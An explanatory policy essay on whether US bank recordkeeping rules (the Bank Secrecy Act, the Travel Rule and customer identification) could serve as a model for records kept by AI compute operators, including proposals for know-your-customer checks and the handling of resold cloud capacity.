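# Bank Secrecy Act Recordkeeping as a Model for Compute Operators' Records

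## What the Bank Secrecy Act requires and what a compute operator could record

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) is a 1970 United States law against bank secrecy. It requires banks and other financial firms to keep records of their customers and payments, and to send some of that information to the government. Since 2023, researchers in AI governance have proposed that compute operators, the firms that run data centers or clusters of AI chips, keep comparable records of who uses large amounts of computing power. Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of these chips, called accelerators, and many developers rent them. When a developer rents chips, the operator is an intermediary in roughly the way a bank is when a customer makes a payment.

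### Why Congress wanted the records

Congress passed the Act after long hearings about bank records that investigators could not obtain. The U.S. Supreme Court described this history in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), where it rejected the constitutional challenges to the Act, some of them as premature. One problem was that Americans used banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade taxes and hide criminal proceeds. Another was that many American banks had long photocopied the checks that customers drew on them, for the banks' own purposes, but some of the larger ones had cut back or stopped.

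The recordkeeping rules therefore mostly made banks continue what most of them had done voluntarily. This matters for the comparison with computing because the law required firms to keep records that they already made and could otherwise have dropped whenever storage became a nuisance. The Court also explained that the duty fell on banks because a bank has its own stake in the checks it handles and is the party an investigator can most easily identify.

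In the Bank Secrecy Act, Congress asked for records with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". An early draft of the bill would have made the Treasury require copies of every item that a bank received for collection or payment, but the final Act let the Treasury Secretary decide which items met the test. The Treasury's first regulations still covered all checks. After a task force consulted banks, trade associations and other agencies, the Treasury narrowed the rule to checks of more than $100 drawn on the bank itself. It also exempted payroll, dividend and benefit checks from accounts that averaged at least a hundred checks a month.

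After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added intelligence and counterintelligence work against terrorism to the uses that can justify requiring a record, as the U.S. Code's *Retention of records by insured depository institutions* shows. The Act's general statement of purpose, in the version that FindLaw gives as current in January 2024, now refers to reports or records that are "highly useful". Nobody applies this test to individual records. The regulations contain a single sentence, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Determination by the Secretary*, in which the Secretary finds that all the records they require are useful enough. The test therefore constrains only the people who write the rules, and only loosely. Bargaining over thresholds and exemptions, rather than the test, narrowed the recordkeeping duty in the 1970s.

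### Records, reports and compliance programs

The BSA today contains three kinds of duty, and talk of "a Bank Secrecy Act for compute" could mean any of them.

A recordkeeping duty requires a firm to make a record and hold it until someone entitled to see it asks. In the 1974 case, depositors and banks argued that compulsory records amounted to a search. The Court rejected the claim because the government could reach the records only through existing legal process. The early regulations covered the identity of account holders, copies of checks, loans over $5,000 not secured by real estate, and instructions to send more than $10,000 out of the country. Later law added wire transfers, and the rules now list the details a bank must keep about them.

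A reporting duty requires a firm to send information to the government without being asked. FinCEN's *The Bank Secrecy Act* describes the events that trigger the two most important reports. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that administers the Act.) A financial institution files a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. It files a suspicious activity report when it notices activity that might signify money laundering, tax evasion or another crime. The currency report dates back to the original Act, and in an older form to Treasury rules of the 1940s. Congress did not require the suspicious activity report until 1992, according to a FinCEN timeline.

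The remaining duty is to run a compliance program, meaning internal procedures to make sure the firm keeps its records and files its reports. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* traces this duty to the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, which first made money laundering a federal crime and directed banks to set up such procedures. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 extended the requirement to all financial institutions and strengthened the rules on identifying customers.

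Recordkeeping and reporting duties differ in what the government learns and when. If a firm only keeps records, officials learn nothing until an incident gives them a reason to ask, and the firm's customers keep most of their privacy in the meantime. A reporting duty informs officials earlier, but it also regularly sends them information about people whom nobody suspects.

The law now covers more businesses than it first did. It began with federally insured banks and let the Secretary add other financial institutions. Congress later required businesses such as car dealers and real estate closing agents to report large cash payments. It also required registration of money services businesses, which are non-bank firms that transmit money, exchange currency or sell money orders or prepaid access. Each of them must also keep a list of the agents through which it sells. A compute operator could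 similarly keep a list of its resellers, since cloud capacity is often sold through them.

### Who runs the computers

The large clouds, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They rent out servers, storage and networking on which customers run their own software, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda offer much the same service on a narrower range of hardware, mostly accelerators. Either kind of provider knows who opened an account and can monitor its own machines, so a single firm has both the customer and usage information that a useful record needs.

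When a reseller buys capacity from a cloud provider and sells it on, the reseller knows the end customer, but the cloud provider sees only chips running under the reseller's account. A data-center landlord knows even less. It supplies the building, power and cooling, while the tenant installs and runs its own servers. The landlord can meter electricity and knows the name on the lease, but it ordinarily can't see who the tenant's customers are or what the chips are doing.

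An AI developer that runs its own cluster has no outside customers to invoice. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give Meta as an example of a company that mainly supplies computing to itself, and argue that such a company should not escape a rule by labeling its use internal. A bank rule is little help here because it assumes two parties. The developer would have to build its record from job-scheduling and maintenance systems, and it would be reporting on its own conduct.

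### What operators already hold

Operators collect data to bill customers, keep machines healthy, catch fraud and meet legal obligations. Heim and colleagues sorted these data into five categories, using conversations with providers and the privacy policies of six of them, large and small. They also asked how easily a customer could disguise the data in each category. In the table, a node is a single computer within a cluster, and telemetry means machine readings.

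| Kind of data | Examples | Do operators collect it now? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses, times of access | Yes | Much of it, yes |
| Billing data | Hardware that the customer requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster telemetry | Power consumption, network traffic between nodes | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | To a degree, probably at a cost in performance |
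| Node telemetry | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do | To a degree, probably at a cost in performance |
| Workload contents | Code, data, training settings | No; operators design their services to keep themselves out | Does not arise |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. There is little reason to doubt the billing row, because a cloud provider needs that data to send correct invoices. A privacy policy is weaker evidence because it describes what a firm reserves the right to collect, which may differ from what it stores and for how long. Only six interviews are relevant to cluster and node telemetry, and they ended in February 2024.

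A job record would summarize one compute job, which is a task, such as training a model, that runs on a set of accelerators for a period. It would list the customer, the hardware, the start and end times, and the amount of computation, but not the customer's code or data. Nearly all of this information is in the first two rows of the table. The customer's name is the weak point, and banks have had trouble with it too. A false name makes an otherwise accurate record unreliable.

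The operator has to calculate the amount of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). It multiplies the number of accelerators by the rated speed of each, the time in use, and utilization, which is the share of the rated speed that the chips actually reach. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. At the H100's rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second, those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate seems to overstate the hardware needed by more than half. Such discrepancies arise easily when rated speed and utilization are assumptions. A record that includes the chip type and hours along with the total would let a later reader redo the calculation.

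An operator cannot tell from billing data alone whether the job trained a model or served a finished one to users. The operator would have to infer that from telemetry or ask the customer.

### Who proposed borrowing from banks

In 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for cloud providers to adopt "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the banking term for identifying customers and verifying who they are. That October, Egan and Heim (2023) published the first detailed scheme, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and American cloud providers were not required to check who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals because they thought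 a ban would cost American firms business and push customers elsewhere. They preferred checks because an operator can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment but cannot take back an exported one.

Egan and Heim turned to banks because finance had the most mature version of such checks, and they drew warnings as well as procedures from it. Regulators left the BSA's reporting rules unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more "structuring", in which customers split a large cash deposit into several smaller ones to stay under $10,000. (Egan and Heim date the criminal ban on structuring to 2001, but FinCEN lists it under the 1986 law.) A developer could similarly split a large training project across accounts or cloud providers. Egan and Heim wanted operators to share information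 to catch this, but conceded that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold of total computation. They suggested initially setting it near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Operators would track each customer's total use, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below the threshold or well above it, so few would need close monitoring. They accepted that the scheme would miss smaller models with dangerous uses, including some relevant to chemical and biological weapons, because a threshold low enough to catch those would give officials too many irrelevant records.

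Heim and colleagues revised the proposal the following year, making customer checks one part of a larger role for operators. Operators would also secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. Recordkeeping now had its own purposes, which were to let governments follow the growth of AI computing, tie usage to real companies, and help investigators establish responsibility after an accident or a crime. They wrote that in many cases the operator should hold the information and release it only under existing legal authority, but should proactively report events such as a very large training run. Congress made a similar division between records and reports in 1970.

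The 2024 paper also covers in-house clusters, which Egan and Heim had left as a possibility for further study, and the computing that runs finished models, which they had excluded. The earlier threshold counted only total operations, but Heim and colleagues want operators to estimate the rate as well. A customer who trains a model partly at one cloud and then moves to another may never reach the threshold for total operations at either, but the speed of the cluster at each would still suggest that training was under way.

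The case for using the 1970 Act as a model is strongest for its least ambitious requirement, recordkeeping, because compute operators already produce billing records they could keep. The case is weaker when proposals ask operators to judge a customer's purpose, because a cloud operator cannot read a customer's code the way a bank can read the amount and payee on a check.

### Six questions for every case

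Bank rules and computing proposals differ in many details, so the table applies the same six questions to the check-copying rule of the 1970s and to Egan and Heim's scheme.

| Question | Check-copying rule | Egan and Heim's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | The bank on which the customer draws the check | The compute operator |
| What does one record cover? | One check | One customer |
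| What triggers it? | An amount above $100, with exemptions | A running total of computation that reaches the threshold |
| What does it contain? | A microfilm or other copy of the check | Company papers, directors, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company), the stated purpose, and whether the operator supplied or refused the computing |
| How long does the firm keep it? | A period that the Treasury Secretary sets | Egan and Heim name no period |
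| Who may read it? | Investigators who use existing legal process | Officials who investigate or check compliance; the operator also reports high-risk customers unasked |

The missing retention period matters because a threshold that adds up a customer's computing over many months works only if the operator still has the figures for the first month.

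## Funds-transfer records and the Travel Rule

A wire transfer leaves no paper check for a bank to copy. Congress addressed this in the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992, which allowed the Treasury and the Federal Reserve Board to require records of transfers. For international transfers, the agencies had to consider both the records' usefulness to investigators and the cost and efficiency of the payments system. They issued the Recordkeeping Rule in January 1995, and FinCEN issued the Travel Rule the same day (Federal Register, 2020). For transfers of $3,000 or more, the Recordkeeping Rule requires each institution to keep certain information, and the Travel Rule requires it to pass certain information to the next institution.

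### What each institution keeps

31 CFR 1020.410 covers banks and 31 CFR 1010.410 covers nonbank firms, but the two rules are nearly identical. BankersOnline's *Sec. 1010.410 Records to be made and retained by financial institutions* reproduces the nonbank version.

| Institution | What it keeps | How it must be able to find the record |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's bank | The sender's name and address, the amount, the date, any payment instructions and the identity of the recipient's bank; also the recipient's name, address, account number or other identifier, if the sender supplied them | By the sender's name, and by account number if the sender has an account used for transfers |
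| Intermediary bank | The payment order or a copy | No specific duty |
| Recipient's bank | The payment order or a copy | By the recipient's name, and by account number on the same condition |
| Money transmitter that accepts the order | The same items as the sender's bank, plus any form that the customer completed or signed | Same as the sender's bank |

Only the first institution has to gather information about the sender. Later institutions, including money transmitters, keep the order they receive or a copy of it, so their information about the sender is only as good as what the first institution gathered.

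The rules require more when the sender is not an "established customer", which roughly means someone who has an account or whose identifying details the firm already has on file. If such a person orders a transfer in person, the firm must examine an identity document before accepting the order. It must also record the document's type and number and the person's taxpayer number, or a passport or alien identification number if there is none. If the order comes in remotely, the firm records the taxpayer number and how the person paid, for example by credit card. If the firm knows that the person placing the order is acting for someone else, it must also record the other person's number, provided the person placing the order knows it. These checks apply to a single payment and are separate from the identity checks that banks make when they open an account.

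Some transfers are exempt, including those in which both the sender and the recipient are banks, securities brokers or government bodies. The exemption covers a bank's own payments but not the payments it forwards for customers.

The rules on loans and cross-border instructions also remain, and both now apply above $10,000. A $12,000 wire to a foreign account therefore falls under both the $3,000 rule and the cross-border rule. The cross-border rule also covers instructions that the customer later cancels, if the firm normally records those.

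| Question | $3,000 payment record | $10,000 credit record | $10,000 cross-border record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the record? | Each institution that handles the transfer | The lender | The institution that gives or receives the instruction |
| What does one record cover? | One payment order | One loan | One instruction, request or advice |
| What triggers it? | An amount of $3,000 or more | An amount above $10,000, unless real estate secures the loan | An amount above $10,000 to or from a person, account or place abroad |
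| What does it contain? | The parties, amount, date, instructions and recipient's institution | The borrower's name and address, amount, date, and nature or purpose of the loan | The instruction |
| How long does the firm keep it? | Five years | Five years | Five years |
| Who may read it? | Examiners, and investigators who use legal process | The same | The same |

Only the credit record has to include a purpose. A bank can wire $1 million for a customer without recording the customer's reason, unless the payment instructions include it.

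### Finding a record again

An investigator usually starts with a name or an account number. If a bank stored its payment orders only by date, someone would have to read through months of them to find one person's transfers. The Recordkeeping Rule therefore requires the sender's and recipient's institutions to be able to retrieve the information by name and, for account holders, by account number. Each institution can either search its transfer records directly or use another record to locate them, such as a customer list that gives the account number.

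An intermediary has no equivalent duty, because neither party has to be its customer. Its copy is mostly useful to someone who already knows the date and the banks involved.

FinCEN relied on this ability to search in early 2026, when it issued a geographic targeting order, which temporarily imposes extra duties on firms in a named area. Banks and money transmitters in two Minnesota counties had to report certain international transfers of $3,000 or more between February 12 and August 10. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Order on Suspected Minnesota Fraud Takes Effect* (2026), the firms did not have to collect anything new, because the order covered data they already had to retain. According to Faegre Drinker's *FinCEN Narrows Minnesota Geographic Targeting Order*, however, firms also had to report the recipient's date of birth, phone number and email address. The $3,000 rule does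 not require any of those, so if this account is correct, many firms would have had to go back to their customers for this information.

By either account, firms had to pick out every transfer that met the criteria, whether or not it looked suspicious. For six months, the order turned a recordkeeping duty into a reporting duty. Searchable records make this change easy, which helps investigators but leaves customers with somewhat less privacy.

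### One payment through three institutions

Suppose Ana has an account at Bank A and wants to send $5,000 to Ben, who has an account at Bank C. The two banks have no direct arrangement, so the payment goes through Bank B.

1. Ana gives Bank A her instruction. The amount is above $3,000, so Bank A makes the record described in the first row of the institutions table.
2. Bank A sends a payment order to Bank B. The order must include Ana's name, address and account number, the amount, the date, the identity of Bank C and whatever Ana supplied about Ben. Bank A must also identify itself.
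3. Bank B keeps a copy and sends a corresponding order to Bank C. It must include the same information, to the extent that it received it from Bank A.
4. Bank C keeps the order and credits Ben's account.

If an investigator later asks who paid Ben, Bank C can name Ana and Bank A. Without the Travel Rule, it might be able to name only Bank B. If Ana had sent $2,000, none of the three banks would have had these duties.

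The third step is the weak point because Bank B can comply with the rule by forwarding an incomplete order. If Bank A leaves out Ana's address, Bank B does not have to ask for it.

The Travel Rule also had a transitional provision for banks that had not yet converted to an expanded message format on Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer system. It let a bank leave the sender's name, address and account number out of the order. The bank then had to supply them within a reasonable time if another bank in the chain asked, either because an agency had made a lawful request or because the other bank needed them for its own compliance program.

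Other countries base their own versions of the Travel Rule on a standard from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. The FATF lets countries set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000 for cross-border transfers. Institutions should still collect and pass on names and account numbers for transfers below the threshold, but they need not verify this information unless they suspect a crime. The FATF's 2025 revision of the standard added duties to obtain and transmit information about recipients, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The American threshold is three times the FATF's maximum, which was one argument for lowering it.

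### The attempt to lower the threshold to $250

In October 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed a $250 threshold for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. The threshold for domestic transfers would have stayed at $3,000, according to FinCEN's *Agencies Invite Comment on Proposed Rule under Bank Secrecy Act*. The proposal would also have made explicit that "money" in the two rules includes cryptocurrency.

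FinCEN relied mainly on about 2,000 suspicious activity reports that money transmitters filed between 2016 and 2019 and that it linked to possible terrorist financing. The reports covered about 1.29 million transfers, 99% of which crossed the US border. The median transfer was $255, and 71% were for $500 or less. FinCEN found a similar pattern in 363 reports about possible fentanyl trafficking, where the median was $283. The agencies also cited criminal cases, including one against a man who had wired $250 to a terrorist organization.

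When the Treasury set the $3,000 threshold in 1995, it said it would watch whether firms were reporting suspicious transfers below that amount, and that it might not need to lower the threshold if they were. By 2020, the agencies had concluded that these reports were not enough, because some firms fail to recognize suspicious activity and some patterns become clear only when someone combines many records.

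The figures show that suspects often send small sums, but showing that small transfers are more suspicious than large ones would require the same figures for ordinary remittances. The sample also includes only transfers that money transmitters had already noticed and recorded under the existing rules. Since the median in the terrorist-financing sample was $255, a $250 threshold would still have missed nearly half of those transfers.

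The Justice Department's money laundering section supported a lower threshold, as it had in 2006, when the agencies first asked for comments on the idea. In 2006 it conceded that some criminals would respond by structuring their payments, and that the smaller payments would be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. The agencies made no change after that consultation. Financial institutions had objected to the burden, and small ones expected particular difficulty, according to K2 Integrity's *Proposal to Revise Recordkeeping and Travel Rule Requirements Poses Implementation Challenges*.

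In 2020, the agencies expected the extra cost to be low because storage had become cheaper and money transmitters now had to watch for suspicious transfers. Some firms already recorded small transfers because a single procedure for all payments cost less than two. The Chamber of Digital Commerce (2020), an industry group, disagreed, saying that a 92% cut in the threshold would affect staff and computer systems and that thirty days was too short to work out the cost. It also objected to a rule stricter than the international standard.

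Coin Center, which campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, objected to the collection of records itself. It warned that the lower threshold would expose more ordinary transactions to "warrantless financial surveillance", as The Block reported. Better storage or a longer comment period would not address this objection.

On November 6, 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve announced that they were withdrawing the proposal (Keely, 2026, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). The withdrawal took effect on November 9 (Federal Register document 2026-22809). The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Some commenters feared that people sending money to relatives abroad would turn to services with less oversight. Others wanted a higher threshold to account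 for inflation since 1995.

The agencies' main reasons were that more than five years had passed, the cryptocurrency industry and the law that applies to it had changed, and further public input would be useful. In giving these reasons, the agencies neither disputed FinCEN's figures on small transfers nor accepted Coin Center's argument about surveillance. The politics had also changed. A month earlier, FinCEN (2026) had withdrawn two other cryptocurrency proposals and described the withdrawals as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda.

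The agencies withdrew only their proposal to amend the Travel Rule, as Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026) pointed out. The Block had wrongly reported that they rescinded the rule itself. The $3,000 threshold remains in force for both the recordkeeping rule and the Travel Rule, and any similar change would need a new round of public comment.

### Thresholds, fields and searches in a compute rule

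A fixed dollar threshold is easy to apply because the payment order includes the amount. Bank A knows that the rule covers Ana's payment as soon as she asks to send $5,000. A compute operator cannot know in advance how much computation a customer will use, but it knows how many accelerators the customer has reserved and for how long. A threshold based on reservation size would therefore work more like the $3,000 trigger than one based on total FLOP.

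Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Consumer prices in the United States have more than doubled since 1995, so the $3,000 rule now covers payments worth less than half as much as the smallest ones it originally covered. The agencies considered lowering the threshold in 2006 and again in 2020, but it is still $3,000. A compute threshold would probably go out of date faster. As chips improve and become cheaper, more ordinary jobs would cross it. Developers are also learning to train equally capable models with less computation, so some jobs that worried officials when they set the threshold would fall below it. A compute rule should therefore include a procedure for revising the threshold, perhaps on a set schedule.

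The cost argument for a low threshold is stronger for computing than for payments, because operators already hold billing data on every paying customer. Coin Center's objection would still apply, since a low threshold would bring students and small companies into a system meant for the largest AI developers. A rule could reduce the intrusion by requiring operators to keep records above a low threshold but report only above a much higher one.

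The short list of fields would also work well for compute jobs. A bank needs nearly all the details in a payment record to make the payment, so recording them adds little work. A job record would be about as short, even if a rule added the customer's address and the reservation as the customer submitted it. The recipient's details usually have no equivalent, because a customer who trains a model keeps the result.

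Some officials would want to add the purpose of the job. The credit record is a better precedent for this than the payment record, but a lender has a reason to ask what a loan is for, because the answer affects the chance of repayment. An operator gets paid whatever the customer does with the chips, so it would have little commercial reason to question the customer's answer. A purpose field should therefore be marked as the customer's own statement.

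Retrievability is the easiest feature of the bank rule to borrow, but searches by name and account number would not be enough. After a cyberattack, for example, an investigator might know which machines were used and on what date, and need to find the customer who was using them. The operator's billing system may list accounts while its scheduling system lists machines. If nothing links the two, the operator can be unable to identify the customer even though it holds all the necessary data. A compute rule could require that records be searchable by customer, account, machine and date, and let operators choose the method, as the bank rule lets banks do.

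### Capacity resold twice

The Travel Rule is most relevant where several firms stand between the chips and the person using them. Suppose a data center owner leases 4,000 accelerators to Reseller 1 for a year. Reseller 1 leases 1,000 of them to Reseller 2, which rents all 1,000 to an AI developer for 60 days. The developer can use 1.44 million accelerator-hours, but the owner's customer records name only Reseller 1.

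An investigator who starts with the owner would have to go to Reseller 1 and then to Reseller 2. The search would fail if either reseller had closed, had kept poor records, or was abroad and refused to answer.

If a compute rule copied the Travel Rule, the developer would be in Ana's position. Reseller 2 would take the role of Bank A because it deals with the developer directly. Reseller 1 would be the intermediary, and the owner would be the last institution in the chain.

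1. Reseller 2 records the developer's name, address and account number, the number of accelerators and the rental dates.
2. It sends this information to Reseller 1.
3. Reseller 1 keeps a copy and forwards the information to the owner.
4. The owner links the developer's name to the 1,000 accelerators and keeps the record.

The owner could then say who was using the chips on any day of the rental. It could also discover, for example, that the same developer had rented another 1,000 of the owner's accelerators through a different reseller, which neither reseller would know. In this respect, the rule could be more useful for computing than for payments, because the owner could add up a customer's use across resellers.

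The timing is harder to copy. Ana's instruction starts the chain of payment orders, so her name is available from the beginning. But resellers may buy capacity before they have found customers for it, so there may be no developer to name when Reseller 1 signs its lease. A compute rule would have to apply each time a reseller assigns chips to a new customer. If the customer changes every few hours, this could require a great many messages.

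The threshold should apply to the size of the final customer's rental, which the reseller closest to that customer would have to calculate. The amount of a payment stays roughly the same as it moves from bank to bank, apart from fees, but resellers can divide their capacity among customers. The owner's lease of 4,000 accelerators might serve one developer or several hundred small customers.

Copying the Travel Rule's words "if received from the sender" would leave a serious gap. If Reseller 2 left out the developer's name, Reseller 1 could forward the incomplete record and still comply. Reseller 2 would have a commercial reason to leave it out, since a supplier that knows the developer's name could offer the developer a better price directly. A stricter rule could forbid Reseller 1 from supplying capacity until it receives the name, but that would not catch a customer who secretly rents the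 chips to someone else. The bank rules have the same limitation, because a firm has to record the person behind an order only when it knows there is one.

Under a compromise based on the old Fedwire provision, each reseller could keep its customers' names and supply them when a firm further along the chain passes on a lawful request. This would protect the resellers' customer lists and avoid constant messages. But the owner could no longer add up a developer's use across resellers, and the name would be lost if Reseller 2 went out of business. A rule could prevent that loss by requiring resellers to deposit their records with an independent custodian.

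A rule modeled on the Travel Rule would not bind Reseller 2 if it operated from another country, because the Travel Rule applies to institutions located in the United States. For payments, the FATF standard partly fills this gap, since most countries have adopted some version of it, but no comparable standard covers the resale of computing power. A US rule would therefore have to work through contracts, with the American owner requiring every reseller, including foreign ones, to collect and forward names as a condition of the lease.

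## Customer identification records and the 2024 Commerce proposal for cloud providers

Banks try to keep false names out of their records by checking each new customer's identity. Since 2003, a rule under the USA PATRIOT Act (31 CFR 1020.220) has required each bank to have a customer identification program (CIP), a written procedure for collecting and verifying identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed Commerce Department rule, would extend much of this program to US cloud providers, but only for their foreign customers.

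### What a bank records when an account opens

Before opening an account, a bank collects the customer's name, address and identification number, and a date of birth if the customer is an individual. The identification number for Americans is a taxpayer number, but foreigners can instead give the number of a passport or similar government document.

The bank must then verify enough of this information to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. It can examine a document, such as a driver's license or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's answers with a credit bureau's files. It may finish verification within a reasonable time after the account opens. Its written program must also cover failed checks, including when the bank will refuse or close an account.

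The bank must keep the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes. It must keep its verification records for only five years after making them. These describe any document it relied on, its other verification steps and how it resolved any discrepancy. If a customer shows a driver's license to open an account in 2010 and closes the account in 2020, the bank must keep the customer's name and taxpayer number until 2025, but it could have discarded its description of the license in 2015.

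### The owners behind a company

Since 2018, FinCEN's Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule has also required banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms to record the beneficial owners of customers that are companies. The bank identifies everyone who owns at least 25% of the company, directly or indirectly, and one person with significant responsibility for running it, as Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains. The bank collects each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number. At most four people can own 25% each, so the list never needs more than five names. If five siblings own 20% each, the bank has to record only the person who runs the company.

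The bank must verify that these people are who they claim to be, but it does not have to establish that they own or control the company. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*, the bank can rely on the customer's own statement unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on that statement. A company could therefore hide its real owner by naming a willing friend with a genuine passport.

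On February 13, 2026, FinCEN relaxed a rule that generally required banks to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account, according to K&L Gates' *FinCEN Relaxes the Requirements to Identify the Beneficial Owners*. Banks may now limit these checks to three occasions, which are when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

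Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026) reported in September that FinCEN was preparing a rule on how banks identify clients and their owners. On November 19, FinCEN published a proposal that would write the February order into the regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026). Banks could also obtain ownership information from third parties if the customer certified it. They could no longer identify a beneficial owner by an individual taxpayer identification number, which the IRS issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. The proposal would also expressly permit banks to ask about immigration status and permission to work. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and only the February order is in force so far.

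WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns that Congress, the states or a later administration may examine how banks justify such questions. A compute operator's customer files could likewise be used for purposes that the drafters of the original rule never considered.

FinCEN went further in cutting back a separate duty under the Corporate Transparency Act, which had required companies to report their owners to a federal database. In August 2026 it permanently exempted US companies and US persons and said it would delete the information US persons had already filed, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners. The rule took effect on August 14, according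 to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN exempted nearly every company that Congress meant to cover, and that deleting the data would violate federal record retention requirements.

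The August rule made banks' files more important, though it did not change what banks must collect. An investigator who wants to know who owns a US company can no longer count on a federal database and may have to find the company's bank first. The bank has no such database to check the company's answer against, and a compute operator that asked a US company about its owners would have the same problem.

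### Customers without accounts

Because a money services business (MSB) often serves people who have no account with it, the rules usually tie identification to the type or size of a transaction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules for Money Services Businesses* (2010) contains most of these identification duties, and 31 CFR 1010.415 covers money orders and similar instruments.

| Service | What triggers the record | What the firm records about the customer | How long it keeps the record |
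|---|---|---|---|
| Money order bought with cash | A purchase of $3,000 to $10,000 | Name, address, date of birth and Social Security or alien identification number | Five years |
| Currency exchange | An exchange of more than $1,000 | Name, address and, unless the order comes by mail or courier, a passport or taxpayer number | Five years |
| Prepaid access under a program | The customer obtains the access | Name, date of birth, address and identification number | Five years after last use |
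| Large sale of prepaid access | Access to more than $10,000 in a day | The same four items | Five years after the sale |

Firms often call the first of these records a monetary instrument log. It also lists the date, amount and serial number of each money order. The log covers purchases only up to $10,000 because a larger cash purchase triggers a currency transaction report. The firm makes no entry for a $2,000 purchase, records a $5,000 purchase in its own log, and reports a $12,000 purchase to FinCEN. If an employee knows that someone has bought two $2,000 money orders on the same day, the firm must treat them as one purchase.

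Prepaid access is money that a customer loads in advance, for example onto a reloadable card. For five years, the company that runs the program must also keep access to the ordinary business records needed to reconstruct loads, purchases, withdrawals and transfers. An investigator can then learn how someone used the card as well as who obtained it.

MSBs must also register with FinCEN within 180 days of starting business and renew every two years. An MSB must register again if its number of agents grows by more than half, or if more than 10% of its equity changes hands and it does not report the transfer to the securities regulator. A foreign MSB doing business in the United States must name a US resident to accept legal papers. A supermarket that only sells another company's money orders does not register, but it appears on that company's list of agents.

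An MSB's agent list gives each agent's name, address, phone number, services, bank, first year as an agent and number of branches, and the months in which the agent handled more than $100,000 of the MSB's business. The MSB updates the list every January and keeps it at a US address, where FinCEN and other law enforcement agencies can ask for it. FinCEN can therefore find out who sells for an MSB without collecting every firm's list each year.

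### Reserved capacity and hourly rental

A customer who reserves 1,000 accelerators for a year is much like a bank's account holder. The customer and the operator negotiate a contract, and the operator has time to identify the company and its owners before work begins. If a customer rents eight accelerators for an afternoon, the same checks could take longer than the job.

A short-term cloud customer differs from someone who buys a money order because the provider normally opens an account even for a small rental. In 2021, companies told the Commerce Department that cloud providers usually require an email address and a payment method, but that there is no standard set of details they collect beyond those. An operator could collect only those two details for small rentals and verify the customer's identity once use passed a threshold, much as a money services business does with currency exchange.

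Operators could total a customer's purchases more reliably than a store clerk can, because their billing systems already add them up. But the one-day period in the money order rule would be too short. A customer who rents 100 accelerators continuously for 90 days uses 216,000 accelerator-hours, but only 2,400 in any one day. The operator would have to add up use over at least a month, and check the customer's identity before the total reached the threshold to avoid interrupting a job.

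Cloud credits resemble prepaid cards in that the person who pays for the computing is sometimes not the one who uses it. For example, an investor or a cloud provider may give credits to a startup. Following the prepaid rule, a provider could identify the recipient and keep that information for a period after the credits are last used.

A cloud provider's list of resellers, like the agent list, could mark the months in which each reseller bought more than a set number of accelerator-hours. This would identify the large buyers without sending their customers' names to the government.

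### The customer record in the Commerce proposal

Commerce based its 2024 proposal on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, addressed foreign hackers who rented American servers, carried out attacks and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added concerns about foreigners who train large AI models on American computers. The identification rules mostly reflect the first order. They cover accelerators, ordinary servers, free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, and have no minimum size.

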